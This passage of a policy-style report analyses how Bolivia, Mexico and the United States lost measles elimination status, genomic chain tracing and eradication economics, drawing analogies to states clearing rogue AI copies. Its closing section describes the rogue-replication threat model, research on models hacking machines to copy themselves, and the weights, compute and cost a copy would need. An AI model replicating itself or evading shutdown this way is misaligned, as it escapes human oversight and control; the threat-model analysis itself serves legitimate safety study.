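Bolivia is the clearest case of a small outbreak that lasted too long. It had 320 cases by mid-September 2025 and only a few each week in 2026. Most cases were in Santa Cruz, the eastern department where many of the country's Mennonites live. PAHO listed Bolivia among eight countries with the shared strain, but the outbreak's original source is unclear. PAHO said in November 2025 that most of the region's outbreaks had started with imported cases, and Bolivia's probably did too.

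Even the number of cases is uncertain. PAHO's August 2026 alert gives 449 for 2025, while La Nación reports 597 and attributes the figure to PAHO. For 2026, the alert gives 65 cases by mid-July, but PAHO had already listed 70 by late May (PAHO 2026), and its risk assessment, published two days before the alert, gives 82 for the same period as the alert (PAHO 2026). La Nación's figure of 108 in mid-November is also lower than the 120 that PAHO gave for early October. Officials may have reclassified some cases or compiled different lists. With so few cases, these discrepancies matter, because a missing case can be the one that shows whether a chain of transmission survived.

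PAHO's August situation report, *Measles in the Region of the Americas* (2026), describes sporadic cases that all belonged to the same outbreak. By then, Bolivia had completed the paperwork to declare the outbreak over in seven of its nine departments. But a new case in La Paz had led that city and neighbouring El Alto to declare an alert, and social unrest had disrupted vaccination in Oruro and Potosí. The health minister, Marcela Flores, said that the government had been rebuilding its response capacity since November 2025, and had spent more than $11 million on vaccines and vaccinated 2.4 million children and young people. These efforts very likely helped keep the outbreak small in 2026, but they did not end the chain of transmission in time.

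### The United States after Texas

Texas declared its outbreak over in August 2025, about seven months after it began. If the virus had died out there, the United States would have kept its status. In its report on Canada's loss, CIDRAP first wrote that the United States might lose its status in January 2026, then withdrew the statement because no single outbreak had lasted long enough. Four days later it added that the CDC had linked later cases elsewhere in the country to the Texas outbreak, mostly on genetic evidence.

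South Carolina and Utah had more than half of the 2,260 US measles cases in the first half of 2026. Measles then spread faster, and by 12 November the CDC had counted 5,412 cases for the year. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports that count, along with large outbreaks in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Indiana and a state of emergency in New York State. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives a count of 6,943 by 3 December, about three times the total for all of 2025 and the highest for any year since 1991. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, and 775 had been hospitalized.

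This growth gives a rough check on R. PAHO counted 119 new US cases in the last two weeks of July. Between 12 November and 3 December there were 1,531, or about 1,020 every two weeks. If each generation of infection takes two weeks, that increase implies an R of about 1.3. PAHO's model gave 1.35 in early August, with an uncertainty range from 1.18 to 1.53. Both are well above the 0.94 estimated for early 2026 from the imported share of cases. Better reporting could account for some of this more than eightfold rise, but hardly all of it.

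The CDC's count of measles deaths has lagged behind the states' counts. In mid-November it had recorded six for the year, while state health departments had recorded ten. By 3 December its count had risen to 12. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin alone had announced nine and three deaths respectively, according to IANS's *US reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). The final figure could well be higher, because the CDC and state epidemiologists are still working on a standard definition of a measles death.

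### The decision of 17 November 2026

The commission met from 10 to 13 November 2026. It found that measles had become endemic again in Bolivia, Mexico and the United States, and PAHO announced on 17 November that all three had lost their status. Measles had spread from a different kind of start in each of the four countries that had now lost elimination since 2024. The table gives PAHO's case counts for 2025 and its count of deaths up to 7 November of that year:

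| Country | First known source | Cases in 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Traveller from the Philippines | 5,462 | 2 |
| Mexico | Boy returning from Texas | 6,614 | 23 |
| United States | Unknown | 2,288 | 3 |
| Bolivia | Unclear | 449 | 0 |

The decision cannot have surprised the three governments. In PAHO's August report, the commission still listed each as having sustained elimination, but with serious or significant concerns. It listed no such concerns for Peru, which went on to have more than 2,500 cases by early October. The ratings were therefore a better guide to existing chains of transmission than to new ones.

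The Americas had 466 confirmed measles cases in 2024, all imported or related to importation, according to PAHO (2026). Entre Líneas' *México, EU y Bolivia pierden su estatus como países libres de sarampión* (2026) reported 58,213 confirmed cases and 82 deaths in the region for 2026 as of 13 November. More than half of the 2026 cases were in a country that kept its elimination status.

### Guatemala

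Guatemala had nine measles cases in 2025 and 41 in the first three weeks of 2026, according to PAHO (2026). The total reached 6,209 by late May and 30,371 by mid-July. It rose by about 24,000 in those eight weeks, but PAHO attributes only 11,455 cases to that period, so officials had probably been slow to confirm thousands of earlier cases. By 9 November, Guatemala had 34,860 cases, or roughly one for every 500 people, and 53 deaths.

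The virus reached all 22 of Guatemala's departments. People aged 20 to 29 accounted for 37% of the cases, far more than any other ten-year age group, though babies under one had the highest case rate. In the United States, half of the patients from January to June 2026 were aged 5 to 19. The American outbreak therefore mostly reflects children who missed their vaccines in the past two decades, while much of Guatemala's reflects vaccination gaps from 20 or 30 years ago. A campaign for schoolchildren would help much more in the United States than in Guatemala.

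PAHO estimated Guatemala's R at 0.66 in August, so the epidemic was shrinking. But Guatemala still reported about 500 more cases between early October and 9 November. Daniel Salas-Peraza of PAHO said it would reach the 12-month limit for continuous transmission on 23 December 2026. Unless the chain of transmission ended in the last few weeks, Guatemala will very probably be the next country to lose its elimination status.

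Guatemala's neighbours have coped much better so far. El Salvador had 53 cases by mid-July, 52 in people who had travelled to Guatemala and one in a traveller to Mexico. PAHO classed all of them as imported, which implies that none of these patients infected anybody in El Salvador. That seems unlikely. Even if R were only 0.1 and infections were as unevenly distributed as in the United States, the chance of 53 importations causing no further cases would be about 1%. Health workers probably missed some local infections, or classed patients as imported because they had recently been to Guatemala, when they had caught measles at home. Still, El Salvador had no large outbreak despite dozens of arrivals, and it reported vaccination coverage above 95% for both doses.

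Belize had seven imported cases, all in people who had been to Guatemala, and three more linked to them. Honduras had five cases imported from Guatemala and one from Italy, but investigators were still looking for the source of another six, so its record is harder to judge.

### How quickly countries responded

PAHO reviewed the early response to 26 measles outbreaks in 2025 and 2026. Only three outbreaks met all three indicators, for detection, identification and response. Reviewers rated 35% of the responses satisfactory, or about nine of the 26. Salas-Peraza presented these results at a conference of tropical medicine specialists, according to IDSA Reporter.

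PAHO wants health workers to investigate a suspected case within 24 to 48 hours and to begin vaccinating the people around it within 72 hours, without waiting for a laboratory result. Patients are infectious before the rash appears, so they have often infected others by the time a doctor recognizes measles. If a team arrives a week late, those people may already be spreading it themselves. Salas-Peraza said that countries often lose the critical first hours.

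The review is good evidence that slow responses are common in the region, but much weaker evidence that they caused the losses. Most of the region's outbreaks end within a year, even though many responses are poor. To measure how much speed matters, PAHO would have to compare how long outbreaks last with fast and slow responses in places with similar immunity. That would be difficult because only three outbreaks met every indicator.

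A slow response and low immunity also tend to occur together. A health department that has lost staff is likely to vaccinate fewer children and take longer to trace contacts. Both problems appear in Bowdish's account of Canada and in the record of Manaus in 2018.

### What the losses have in common

In Canada, Texas and Chihuahua, the virus first took hold in a small group with low vaccination coverage and close ties to similar groups elsewhere. A family visit or religious gathering can carry the virus to another such community before it runs out of susceptible people in the first, even if the two are a thousand kilometres apart and everyone in between is immune. A map of vaccination rates would show the communities but not the ties between them.

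In Mexico and Guatemala, measles spread nationwide and infected large numbers of adults, which implies that immunity was too low in the general population as well as in pockets of low vaccination coverage. The outbreaks started in those vulnerable communities and continued because of the wider gaps in immunity.

Wealth did little to protect countries from losing elimination status. Canada and the United States lost it, while El Salvador, a far poorer country, had kept it. Wealth does seem to affect how many patients die. By November 2025, Mexico had 23 deaths and Canada had two, although their case counts were of the same order of magnitude. But if Mexico missed more of its mild cases, its death rate would look higher than it was.

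The way a country organizes health care does not predict whether it keeps elimination either. The United Kingdom and Canada provide care free of charge to nearly everyone, the United States relies heavily on private insurance, and all three lost elimination. A free vaccine removes one obstacle, but it does not help a family that has no doctor nearby or does not want the vaccine.

Politics is the most disputed factor, above all in the United States. According to La Nación, some experts and the Democratic opposition accuse the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of contributing to the resurgence through his hostility to vaccines. Kennedy replied that he continues to recommend the measles vaccine. PAHO counts the US chain from 20 January 2025, and Kennedy took office on 13 February, so his decisions as secretary cannot have started it. The unvaccinated schoolchildren of Gaines County had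 missed their doses years earlier. Kennedy's record could still have affected how many people got vaccinated once measles was spreading. The share of kindergarten children with both doses fell slightly further, to 92.4% in 2025–26, but it had been falling since 2019–20. Canada lost its status first, under governments that promoted vaccination throughout.

The source of the importations may matter most for countries that want to clear rogue AI copies together. Measles reached Mexico from the United States, and El Salvador from Guatemala, while all four countries officially had elimination status. A country that guarded only against arrivals from places where measles had never been eliminated would have missed both. Similarly, a cooperating country might receive a rogue AI copy from another member of the group whose defences had weakened. The group's rules could make this more likely if members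 checked traffic from outside more carefully than traffic from each other.

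## How to tell a surviving chain from a new arrival

If a country has measles in one January and again in the next, the virus may have survived there all year, or it may have died out and come back from abroad. The number of cases could be the same either way, but the country loses its elimination status if a single chain of transmission lasts 12 months. A new importation starts a new chain, and the 12 months begin again.

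Whether the US measles outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 formed a single chain depended largely on how the virus reached Utah. The Texas outbreak began in January 2025 and seemed to die out that summer. By then measles was spreading in Utah, where officials identified the first patient in June. If the virus came from Texas, directly or through other states, the US chain passed 12 months in January 2026. If a traveller brought it from abroad, Utah's chain was only about seven months old then.

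### Contact tracing

Health workers ask each patient where they went and whom they met in the weeks before the rash, then look for a known case among those contacts. When this works, it shows who infected whom, where and when. It fails when a patient caught the virus from a stranger, or from someone who never saw a doctor.

Investigators can rarely trace a long chain completely. If they find the source of each infection 90% of the time, their chance of finding all 26 links in a year-long chain is 0.9^26, or about 6%.

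According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, Utah officials established that the first confirmed patient in the state's outbreak could not have caught measles in another country or even another state. Somebody else in Utah must have had it earlier. The state epidemiologist, Leisha Nolen, said her team had retraced the patient's movements and contacts without finding the source. A CDC investigator who worked on later cases along the Arizona border heard of people who had rashes that June but declined testing, and families there were often reluctant to answer questions. No interview during the outbreak pointed to an infection caught abroad, though Nolen's team could not rule one out.

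### Genotype, lineage and whole genome

Virus genetics can fill some of these gaps. The measles genome is nearly 16,000 letters long, and each letter stands for one of four molecules. The virus occasionally makes copying errors as it multiplies, and patients pass these mutations on. Viruses that share several unusual mutations very probably descend from the same recent ancestor.

Viruses of the same genotype may have circulated on several continents for decades, so laboratories usually identify a lineage by reading a stretch of 450 letters from one gene. Each version of that stretch has its own number in an international database. Version 9171 of genotype D8, which PAHO calls the Ontario lineage, has dominated North American cases since 2025. Whole genome sequencing reads almost all of the virus's 16,000 letters.

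Argentina's cases in 2025 show how laboratories and contact tracers can work together. PAHO (2025) describes importations of the Ontario lineage and two cases from England that carried a genotype B3 lineage. Tracing, genotyping or both tied another 24 cases to a chain that began with cases imported from Russia. Investigators were still trying to find the source of four more.

Genetic differences are good evidence that two outbreaks are separate. They showed that the virus on the cruise ship in São Paulo in 2019 did not come from Brazil's northern outbreak. A match is weaker evidence of a connection, and has become even weaker because so few genotypes still circulate. PAHO (2023) reported that every virus sequenced in the Americas from 2018 to 2022 was either D8 or B3.

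From 2018 to 2020, genotype D8 accounted for an average of 94% of sequenced cases. If unrelated importations came in the same proportions, two of them would share a genotype about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), compared with 10% if there were ten equally common genotypes. The shares among cases are a rough guide to the shares among importations, since one large outbreak can dominate the count. Unrelated importations were still likely to match in 2022, when B3 rose to 89.5% of sequenced cases and the same calculation gives 81%.

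Surviving chains become harder to tell from new arrivals as measles declines worldwide. A genotype disappears when the last chain carrying it ends, so new importations tend to look more alike as fewer chains remain.

A matching lineage is somewhat better evidence, but the standard stretch used to compare viruses is only 450 letters, less than 3% of the genome, and may stay the same for years. That is why the stretch from the virus in Boa Vista matched samples from 15 countries in 2018. In Utah, researchers used whole genomes to find out how closely the state's viruses matched others of the same strain, according to KFF Health News' *While Scientists Race To Study Spread of Measles in US*.

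### ProPublica's analysis

ProPublica compared more than 1,800 whole genomes from the United States and Canada, all of strain 9171 or its direct descendants. Most came from the CDC, Utah's public health laboratory and Canada's public health agency, through the open database Pathoplexus. ProPublica left out genomes with less than 90% of their letters readable, then used standard software to sort the viruses into a family tree by their shared mutations.

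The genome of a virus collected in Utah in May 2026 differed by only 12 letters from that of a virus from the first days of the Texas outbreak, in January 2025. The earliest of these mutations appeared a few weeks into the outbreak, and by May 2025 a patient in Texas had a virus with five of them. A virus with the same five was found in Utah in June, and the other seven appeared later.

The five shared mutations are stronger evidence than the low total. The same five changes are extremely unlikely to have arisen twice by chance, so the Utah virus and the Texas virus of May 2025 almost certainly had a common ancestor that carried all five.

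Separate importations would probably have looked different. Twelve mutations in 16 months is about nine a year. If Texas and Utah had each received the virus from abroad, and the two viruses had last shared an ancestor in January 2024, the Texas virus would have gained about nine mutations by January 2025 and the Utah virus about 21 different ones by May 2026. They would have differed at about 30 letters, and the Utah virus would have lacked the mutations that arose during the Texas outbreak.

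The two viruses would have looked identical on the usual laboratory test, because none of the 12 mutations falls within the standard 450 letters it covers. Rogue AI copies might be harder to trace in this respect, because an exact copy of a weights file has no copying errors to compare.

The earliest mutation defines a branch of the family tree, and that branch contains 627 of the genomes, from 16 states. Viruses with all five mutations also infected patients in Iowa, North Dakota, Minnesota and Alaska in May and June 2025, at about the time measles appeared in Utah.

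### Did the virus leave the country and return?

Mutations do not show which country the virus was in when it acquired them. If measles spread from Texas to Mexico in early 2025, it would have kept mutating there at about the same rate. A traveller could then have brought it to Utah with all five mutations, and that would count as a new importation. This is plausible, because officials traced the outbreak in Chihuahua to a boy who had visited Gaines County.

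Mexican genomes could help to settle the question, but nobody had published any when ProPublica did its analysis. None of the more than 400 public genomes from Canada belonged to the branch found in Utah, but this is only weak evidence that the virus didn't pass through Canada, because none of them came from Ontario, one of the worst-affected provinces.

If some of the later Utah mutations had appeared in Mexico first, the virus would be much more likely to have returned from Mexico. Daniel Salas-Peraza of PAHO told ProPublica that US scientists hoped to find mutations that had arisen in another country, which might substitute for the missing contact tracing. He said no country had tried this before.

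Even a full set of genomes might not have been enough. The virus gains about one mutation every six weeks, or every three generations of infection, so a short stay in Mexico could have left no trace in its genome. For the same reason, consecutive patients often have identical viruses, and investigators can rarely establish who infected whom from genomes alone.

The CDC made a similar point in its reply to ProPublica: "Sequencing alone cannot determine whether transmission has been continuous or sustained." It added that scientists had to interpret the genomes together with travel histories and known exposures. The agency was right, but it would not say whether its investigators had linked any Utah case to an outbreak abroad, the finding that would have helped the country most.

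US officials had also given different impressions of the evidence. In November 2025, the CDC's leader at the time said preliminary genomic work suggested no direct link between the Utah and Texas cases. The health department later told ProPublica that state laboratories had done that work. Also in November, the CDC linked later cases elsewhere in the country to Texas, mostly on genetic evidence. Both statements could be true if the virus reached Utah through other states, but the chain would then still have been unbroken within the United States.

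On the public evidence, an unbroken US chain was the most likely explanation. Alberto Severini, a retired measles virologist who spent two decades at Canada's public health agency, thought the United States would struggle to show otherwise unless the CDC had unreleased evidence. If the virus had returned from abroad, an infected traveller must have gone undetected, and either further importations or rapid domestic spread must have brought the same branch to Iowa, North Dakota, Minnesota and Alaska. Frequent family visits across the border make that possible, but it is a more complicated explanation.

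### The Lancet letter

CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026) describes a 2026 letter in The Lancet that used case counts instead of genomes. The researchers estimated R for each day from cases reported by state health departments from January 2025 to February 2026. R was above 1 on 285 of 376 days, so they inferred that measles had probably been spreading within the country for most of the previous year.

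They also checked seven indicators of elimination that the CDC established in 2000, including measures of incidence, transmission and immunity. The country had already failed four and was unlikely to meet the other three.

These indicators differ from PAHO's 12-month rule, and at least one, which requires fewer than one case per 10 million people a year, is much stricter. The United States was far above that limit in early 2026, with more than 90 cases per 10 million. But its average from 2001 to 2017 was also above the limit, at about 130 cases a year, or roughly four per 10 million, and it kept its elimination status throughout. Failing this indicator therefore reflects how many cases a country had and does not establish that any chain lasted a year.

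An R above 1 does not show that a chain has survived either. Suppose a traveller brings measles to Ohio in January, and the outbreak grows until a vaccination campaign ends it in May. Another traveller starts an outbreak in Oregon in April, and a third starts one in Maine in July. National R could be above 1 on most days of the year even if no chain lasted more than five months.

Imported cases can also distort R if the calculation treats them as local infections. If 10 infected travellers arrive in one two-week period and 20 in the next, and none of them infects anybody, the number of cases doubles and the calculation gives an R of 2, although the true value is zero. This distortion probably had little effect on the US estimates, because only 6% to 10% of cases were imported.

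A chain can also last for months after R has fallen below 1, as Mexico's did in 2026.

The letter is still good circumstantial evidence, because ending every chain is hard when there are so many. The United States averaged about 90 new cases every two weeks in 2025. Even if R had been only 0.94, a chain starting from one of those cases would have had about a 0.7% chance of lasting a year. The chance of at least one of 90 such chains lasting that long is 1 − 0.993^90, or about 47%. With R above 1 for most of the year, the chance would have been considerably higher, unless health workers had brought every outbreak under control.

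### What the commission concluded

In November 2026 the commission found that the same genotype and lineage had circulated in the United States without interruption for at least 12 months, Xinhua reported.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘A very sad moment’: U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026) reports that PAHO based its assessment of the United States on analyses by the CDC and an independent group of measles experts. The independent group may have been the National Sustainability Committee, an outside panel that receives the CDC's findings and submits them to the commission, according to Straight Arrow News' *America’s measles elimination status is under review. Here’s what that means*. It is unclear from accounts of the decision whether either analysis ruled out reimportation from Mexico.

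By November, the commission may not have needed to rule out the possibility that Utah's outbreak began with an infected traveller from abroad. PAHO had invited the United States to present its case in April, but US officials asked for more time. In April, the outbreak was about ten months old, so proof of this might have saved the country's elimination status. The outbreak passed the one-year mark in June, as The Salt Lake Tribune notes. After that, the same proof would no longer have been enough unless officials could also show that Utah's own chain had been broken. The delay gave scientists time to finish their analysis, but it also made the analysis much less useful for keeping the country's status.

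CDC figures suggest that some outbreaks lasted a long time. By 12 November, the agency had attributed 1,385 of the year's cases to outbreaks that began in 2025, according to Contagion Live.

### Who has to prove it

Nobody can document every link in a year-long chain, so the commission has to decide what to assume about the gaps. In practice, the country bears much of the burden of proof. ProPublica reported that the United States would need to make a strong case that measles had not been spreading continuously.

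The commission reviews evidence that countries submit, so it also has to judge how far to trust that evidence. Salas-Peraza told KFF Health News that PAHO expects countries to be transparent and asks how they reached their findings and whether they considered other explanations. In Scientific American's *The U.S. Might Lose Its Measles-Free Status Soon*, the commission's chair, Jon Andrus, said it also considers vaccination coverage and a country's ability to detect cases.

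It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the country, because its government controls most of the evidence. If the commission treated every unexplained case as a new importation, a government could keep its elimination status by tracing fewer contacts.

According to the CIDRAP opinion piece, a health system that cannot tell endemic measles from elimination is already failing. That is a reasonable criticism of the contact tracing, which state and local health departments had to do after losing federal money and staff. It is less fair to the genetic evidence, because the CDC could not publish genomes that only Mexico or Ontario had.

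The dispute was also political. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, predicted in Maxmen (2026) that the Trump administration would cast doubt on any studies that linked the outbreaks and play down the loss of status. Ralph Abraham, then the CDC's principal deputy director, had said that losing the status would not mean measles was widespread. He was right about the definition, as Bolivia's small outbreak shows, but the United States had just had its highest annual case count since 1991. Contagion Live reported that after the decision, the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, said that vaccination, not the designation, protects Americans, and that the agency was committed to regaining the status.

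A country that sequences hundreds of measles viruses gives the commission the evidence it needs to withdraw elimination status, while one that sequences very few may only be asked for better data. The four countries with too little data in 2023 received an undetermined status rather than a finding of endemic measles. This gives governments some reason to look less carefully, and a time limit on the undetermined status might weaken that incentive.

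## Staying clear while other countries are not: costs and cooperation

A country that has eliminated measles has to keep paying to vaccinate children, investigate rashes and contain outbreaks for as long as the virus exists anywhere. Worldwide eradication is harder, but it would let countries stop much of this spending.

### What the world saved on smallpox

By 1967, rich countries had eliminated smallpox, but it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year in poorer ones. The rich countries kept vaccinating, even though the vaccine killed a few people in every million who received it. The United States ended routine childhood vaccination in 1972, when few countries still had the disease, but the whole world could safely stop only after the last natural infection in 1977.

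In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox saves the world about $1.35 billion a year. International donors spent about $100 million on the effort over ten years. Economists discount future money, usually by a few percent a year, because people value it less than money today. At 3%, saving $1.35 billion a year forever is worth $45 billion now (1.35/0.03), or 450 times what the donors spent. But the countries that still had smallpox paid about two-thirds of the total cost, and including their spending lowers the return to about 150 to one.

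Measles eradication would save less, because countries would probably keep giving children at least one dose. *Cost effectiveness of measles eradication* (Bishai, Johns and colleagues, 2010) considers dropping only the second dose. *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* points out that a country that stops vaccinating altogether gets the full savings but also takes on a possibly great risk that the disease will return. After five years without vaccination, nearly every child under five would be susceptible to a virus that escaped from a laboratory.

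Barrett and Hoel (2007) calculated that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high rate forever. When a disease is almost gone, a little more spending would eradicate it and end most of the later costs. Yet countries that have eliminated measles are trying to keep a high rate forever, and they have little choice, because none of them can eradicate measles by itself.

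### The weakest link

A disease survives if even one country fails to eliminate it. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), writes this as a condition on the lowest immunity level in any country:

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R0

where p₁ to p_N are the immune shares in each of N countries. If R0 is 15, every country needs at least 93.3%. Suppose nine countries of equal size reach 99% and a tenth reaches 80%. The average is 97.1%, but measles continues in the tenth country and the other nine have to keep guarding against it. Economists call eradication a weakest-link public good, because everyone benefits from it but the country that does least decides whether it happens.

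Sometimes elimination benefits each country enough that it goes ahead without waiting for the others. Diplomacy matters more when elimination is worthwhile for a country only if all the others do it too.

This example uses two identical countries and invented costs. Controlling measles costs each country $60 million a year in vaccination and illness. Eliminating it costs each $80 million a year, because the last unvaccinated children are the hardest to reach. If both eliminate measles and keep it out for ten years, the disease disappears and, to keep the example simple, all spending stops. If only one country eliminates measles, it pays $80 million a year indefinitely, while its neighbour's costs fall to $57 million a year because fewer infected travellers arrive.

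At a discount rate of 3%, the total costs in today's money, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B controls | B eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| A controls | A 2,000, B 2,000 | A 1,900, B 2,667 |
| A eliminates | A 2,667, B 1,900 | A 682, B 682 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do. Elimination would cost A $667 million more than control if B stops at control, but would save A $1,218 million if B also eliminates measles. Both countries could therefore settle at control, since neither would gain by switching alone, even though control costs each of them almost three times as much as joint eradication.

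On these figures, elimination is the better choice for A if B has more than about a 35% chance of completing it. But eradication requires every country to succeed. With 20 other countries, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is 36%. With 100, it is 0.6%. A real country could give up after a few years of failure, so trying is less risky than this calculation implies, but it shows why governments want assurance about the others before they commit.

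In Barrett's model, which assumes all countries are identical, it is never stable for some countries to eliminate a disease while others only control it. But measles is split this way in the real world, where a little under half of WHO's members have verified elimination. Countries differ in wealth and in how much they will spend to prevent a child's death, and many evidently think elimination is worth the money whatever their neighbours do.

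### When it pays to fund a neighbour

Barrett also describes a harder case, in which the last country with the disease would lose by eliminating it even after all the others had. Suppose country B is poor, vaccinates few children and spends only $15 million a year on measles, which has a present value of $500 million. Ten years of elimination would cost it $682 million in present value, leaving it $182 million worse off. Country A would save $1,318 million if both countries moved from control to eradication. Any payment from A to B between $182 million and $1,318 million would therefore leave both better off.

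A rich country gains from funding its neighbour's programme when its own savings exceed the neighbour's loss. If country A has already eliminated measles and intends to keep it out on its own, its savings would be even larger, at $1,985 million.

Smallpox easily met this condition. Eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, worth around $5 billion in total, so the country could have paid the whole international bill and received 50 times what it spent. The campaign still nearly ran out of funds. Barrett quotes its leader, D. A. Henderson, as saying that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. Barrett offers two explanations: each government hoped others would pay, and the benefits were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them.

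The finances are less favourable for measles. Bishai and colleagues estimated that eradication would save high-income countries $2.3 billion to $3.7 billion, while other countries would have to spend roughly $12 billion to $17 billion more over 40 years. They put the savings at about 10% of the added global cost, though dividing the ranges gives 14% to 31%. In either case the savings would not cover the added cost, so aid or the poorer countries' own budgets would have to pay for most of it. The savings are probably larger now, because the estimate assumed that rich countries would stay clear of measles.

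Neighbours have sometimes paid for smaller projects. According to the health economist Ramanan Laxminarayan and two colleagues, South Africa funded work against malaria in Swaziland and southern Mozambique. Outside money also helped Venezuela end its measles outbreak in 2019.

### Models of countries linked by travel

Klepac, Laxminarayan and Grenfell (2011), in *Synthesizing epidemiological and economic optima for control of immunizing infections*, modelled populations that exchange infected travellers and weigh the cost of vaccination against the cost of illness. They assumed that vaccination would have to continue after elimination. When few infected people cross the border, the best policy for each population is also the best for all of them together. When many cross, the best policy for one population can differ from the best for the whole group. If vaccination is much more expensive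 in one place than another, the place where it is cheaper may be unable to eliminate the disease even when elimination would be its best policy.

Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, asked whether countries would keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. They simulated up to 15 identical countries and a disease with an R0 of 5. Acting alone, each country vaccinated less and paid more than it would have under full cooperation. Some countries could form a coalition and raise their coverage together, but this also reduced the number of infected travellers reaching the others, which could benefit without joining. With 15 countries, the only stable coalition had three members.

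The threat of travel restrictions changed this result. A large coalition would gain more than it lost by restricting travel with outsiders, so the threat was credible, and a coalition of all 15 became stable without ever having to carry it out. Real governments might find it harder to make such a threat credible. Klepac and colleagues cite an estimate that extensive restrictions would cost the United States 0.8% of its GDP, and people with measles can travel for several days before they have a rash.

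They also simulated eight countries where illness was far more costly in some than in others. On its own, the country with the lowest cost of illness vaccinated nobody. Under full cooperation, it vaccinated more than 30% of its people. This raised its own costs, but the others saved enough to compensate it.

### Spending at home or abroad

Klepac told Freiberger (*Can game theory help to vaccinate the world?*, 2022) that countries are tempted to focus only on themselves. In her 2011 model, a country with a limited budget might do best in the short term by spending it all at home, but sharing it with its neighbour was better in the long term.

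Other models lead to different advice because they address different problems. *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* found that two populations should share scarce doses equally once more than one infected person in 100 contributes to infection in the other population. Rowthorn, Laxminarayan and Gilligan, in *Optimal control of epidemics in metapopulations*, studied how to allocate limited treatment and recommended prioritizing the region with less infection. Measles is not much like either situation, because the vaccine is cheap and the hard part is getting it to children.

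The formula for chains below the threshold may be more useful here. It gives 280 cases a year for a country with 28 importations and an R of 0.9. Reducing importations by a tenth would prevent 28 of them, while reducing R by a tenth would prevent 133. At an R of 0.4, reducing importations by a tenth would prevent about five cases, and reducing R by a tenth about three. The two changes prevent the same number of cases at an R of about 0.5. A country near the threshold should therefore raise immunity at home first, unless reducing importations is much cheaper, while a country with strong immunity has more to gain from work abroad that reduces importations.

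Vaccinating more children may well be cheaper in poor countries than in rich ones. Bishai and colleagues estimated that permanently reaching new children in poor countries would cost $18 to $38 per child per year. They assumed $200 for families in rich countries who resist vaccination, because nobody had managed to estimate the true cost.

### When the weakest link is a rich country

Barrett's discussion of financing is mostly about rich countries paying for poor ones. But Canada and the United States could afford to keep measles out and still failed, and Mexico could hardly have stopped the virus coming from Texas by offering to pay for vaccination in Gaines County.

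Governments that want to eliminate a disease can also fail. India had a strong economic reason to eliminate smallpox and tried to do so alone, but according to Barrett it lacked the technical and managerial skills. He suggested in 2004 that eradicating polio might depend on the Nigerian state of Kano, where leaders had suspended vaccination over rumours about the vaccine. The virus spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it.

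Long success against measles may itself create weak links by making people less willing to vaccinate. *Migrations, vaccinations and epidemic control* (2017) models people who accept a vaccine only if the risk of disease seems high enough. In the model, people in a healthy region accept it because they live near a region where the disease is endemic, which implies that people far from any measles would be less willing. In 2010, Bishai and colleagues doubted that such reasoning mattered much, since parents in the Americas had kept vaccinating after measles became rare, but coverage in the region began to decline the next year.

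These cases undermine the idea that money from rich countries would be enough, and they make it harder to predict where eradication would fail. The condition on the lowest immunity level still holds and, if anything, is stricter than Barrett's formula implies, because the weakest link can be one school district in a country with high average immunity.

### Staying clear alone

A country with an R well below 1 can keep its elimination status while measles spreads in neighbouring countries, as the United States did for 25 years. Klepac and colleagues accept that the size of an outbreak depends mainly on local immunity. In their simulation of eight countries, the one with the highest cost of illness vaccinated above the threshold but still had infections. They say it could not reach elimination, but by PAHO's definition it probably could, because imported cases would cause only short chains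 of transmission.

A country can stay free of endemic measles without worldwide eradication, or even a well-vaccinated neighbour. But until measles is eradicated everywhere, the country has to keep paying for its defences and worrying about a future lapse. In the two-country example, staying clear alone costs $2,667 million, almost four times as much as joint eradication, and the country has to maintain its immunity every year.

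A country can also stay clear on its own much more easily with measles than with a disease that leaves no lasting immunity. Laxminarayan and colleagues count 23 islands or close neighbours among the 25 countries that eliminated malaria under the global programme of the 1950s, and they describe the other two, Chile and Israel, as islands in effect. Zimbabwe interrupted malaria transmission in the 1960s, but its neighbours did not make similar efforts, and it later had some of the highest malaria levels in Africa. Malaria may be the closer parallel for states that cooperate against rogue AI copies, since a computer that has been cleared of one can usually run another.

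## Whether AI copies could survive outside the cooperating countries

Countries that cleared rogue AI copies from their territory would face the problem Zimbabwe had with malaria only if copies could last for years elsewhere. There is no known case of copies lasting that long, but in 2026 researchers showed that AI models could break into poorly protected machines and set up working copies there.

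### What a copy would need

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the first full statement of the problem, the rogue replication threat model, in 2024. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent would need a copy of the weights, computing power that it paid for or stole access to, and time before anyone found it.

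AI companies have since given the risk less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. It reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release. Models' scores on replication tests were rising in the same period, so the changes are not evidence that the ability was out of reach.

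The hardware an AI copy needs depends heavily on the model. Some of the largest may have more than 5 trillion weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At one byte each, those weights would fill 50 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means a data centre. Qwen3.5-122B, a downloadable Chinese model, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs only one A100, an older chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. An agent that could earn or steal $50 a day could keep this model running indefinitely.

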